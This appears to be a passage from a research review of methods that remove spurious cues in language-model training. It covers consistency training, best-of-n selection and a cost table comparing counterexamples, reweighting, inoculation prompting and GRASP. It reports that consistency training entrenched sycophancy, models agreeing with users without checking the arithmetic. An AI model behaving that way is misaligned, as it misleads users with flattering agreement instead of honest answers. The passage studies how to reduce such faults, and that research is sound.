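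Consistency training had no systematic effect on that cue, reducing the fault in 50% of 173 runs. One method, which trains the model to give the same answer with and without a biasing cue in the prompt, lowered the error rate by 13.2 points on average. Another, which matches the model's internal activations instead, raised it by 9.5 points. With 20 runs each, neither result was statistically significant.

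Consistency training entrenched sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced it. The sycophancy in this experiment also came from a spurious cue. Users in the training data proposed answers to arithmetic problems and were always right, so a model could learn to agree without doing the arithmetic. Consistency training can therefore strengthen at least one kind of shortcut.

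Africa and Mani prove that sampling several answers and training on the one with the highest score increases a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it. For example, if half of a model's answers follow a cue and those answers always score higher than the rest, the best of three follows the cue 87.5% of the time. In their experiments, however, the scores were only weakly related to the faults, so selection can't explain most of the effects. Selection may still matter for sycophancy, because training on the model's own answers without selection didn't increase sycophancy.

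Consistency training may suppress faults that vary with the prompt and strengthen those that stay the same. For example, a model that agrees with every user is already consistent, so the training could reinforce its agreement. It could also reinforce a model's reliance on word overlap if the model follows that cue however the question is phrased. Training on the model's answer to a "clean" prompt helps only if that answer doesn't already follow the cue, so developers should remove known cues before consistency training.

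### Costs and losses on ordinary tests

| Method | Prior knowledge of the cue | Extra work | Result on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding counterexamples | Yes, and of the grammar that breaks it | A program generates about 1,200 pairs | No change on MNLI |
| Balancing by rewriting | No, but someone should check what the search names | An extra fine-tune, the search and the rewriting | MNLI −0.5, QQP −0.6 |
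| Razor | Only that it consists of particular words | Scoring and rewriting | MNLI +0.2, QQP −0.8 |
| Reweighting | Only a list of words to balance | One calculation for the whole dataset | A change of about 1 point |
| Warning in the prompt | Yes, or a search | An extra sentence in every query | MNLI +1.5 to +3.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, in words the model can follow | An extra sentence in every training prompt | No significant loss without the cue |
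| GRASP | No, if its assumptions hold | A second fine-tune | 93.9% to 92.3% on insecure code |

The extra training takes little compute for models of this size. Each of Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took three or four hours on a single GPU. Rewriting takes more compute as the dataset grows, because a language model has to produce every new example and may need several attempts.

A slightly lower score on ordinary tests can be an expected result of removing a cue rather than a fault. The cue still predicts the right answer on those tests, so a model that stops using it should lose the points it had gained by guessing. The size of the drop depends on how often the cue decided the model's answer.
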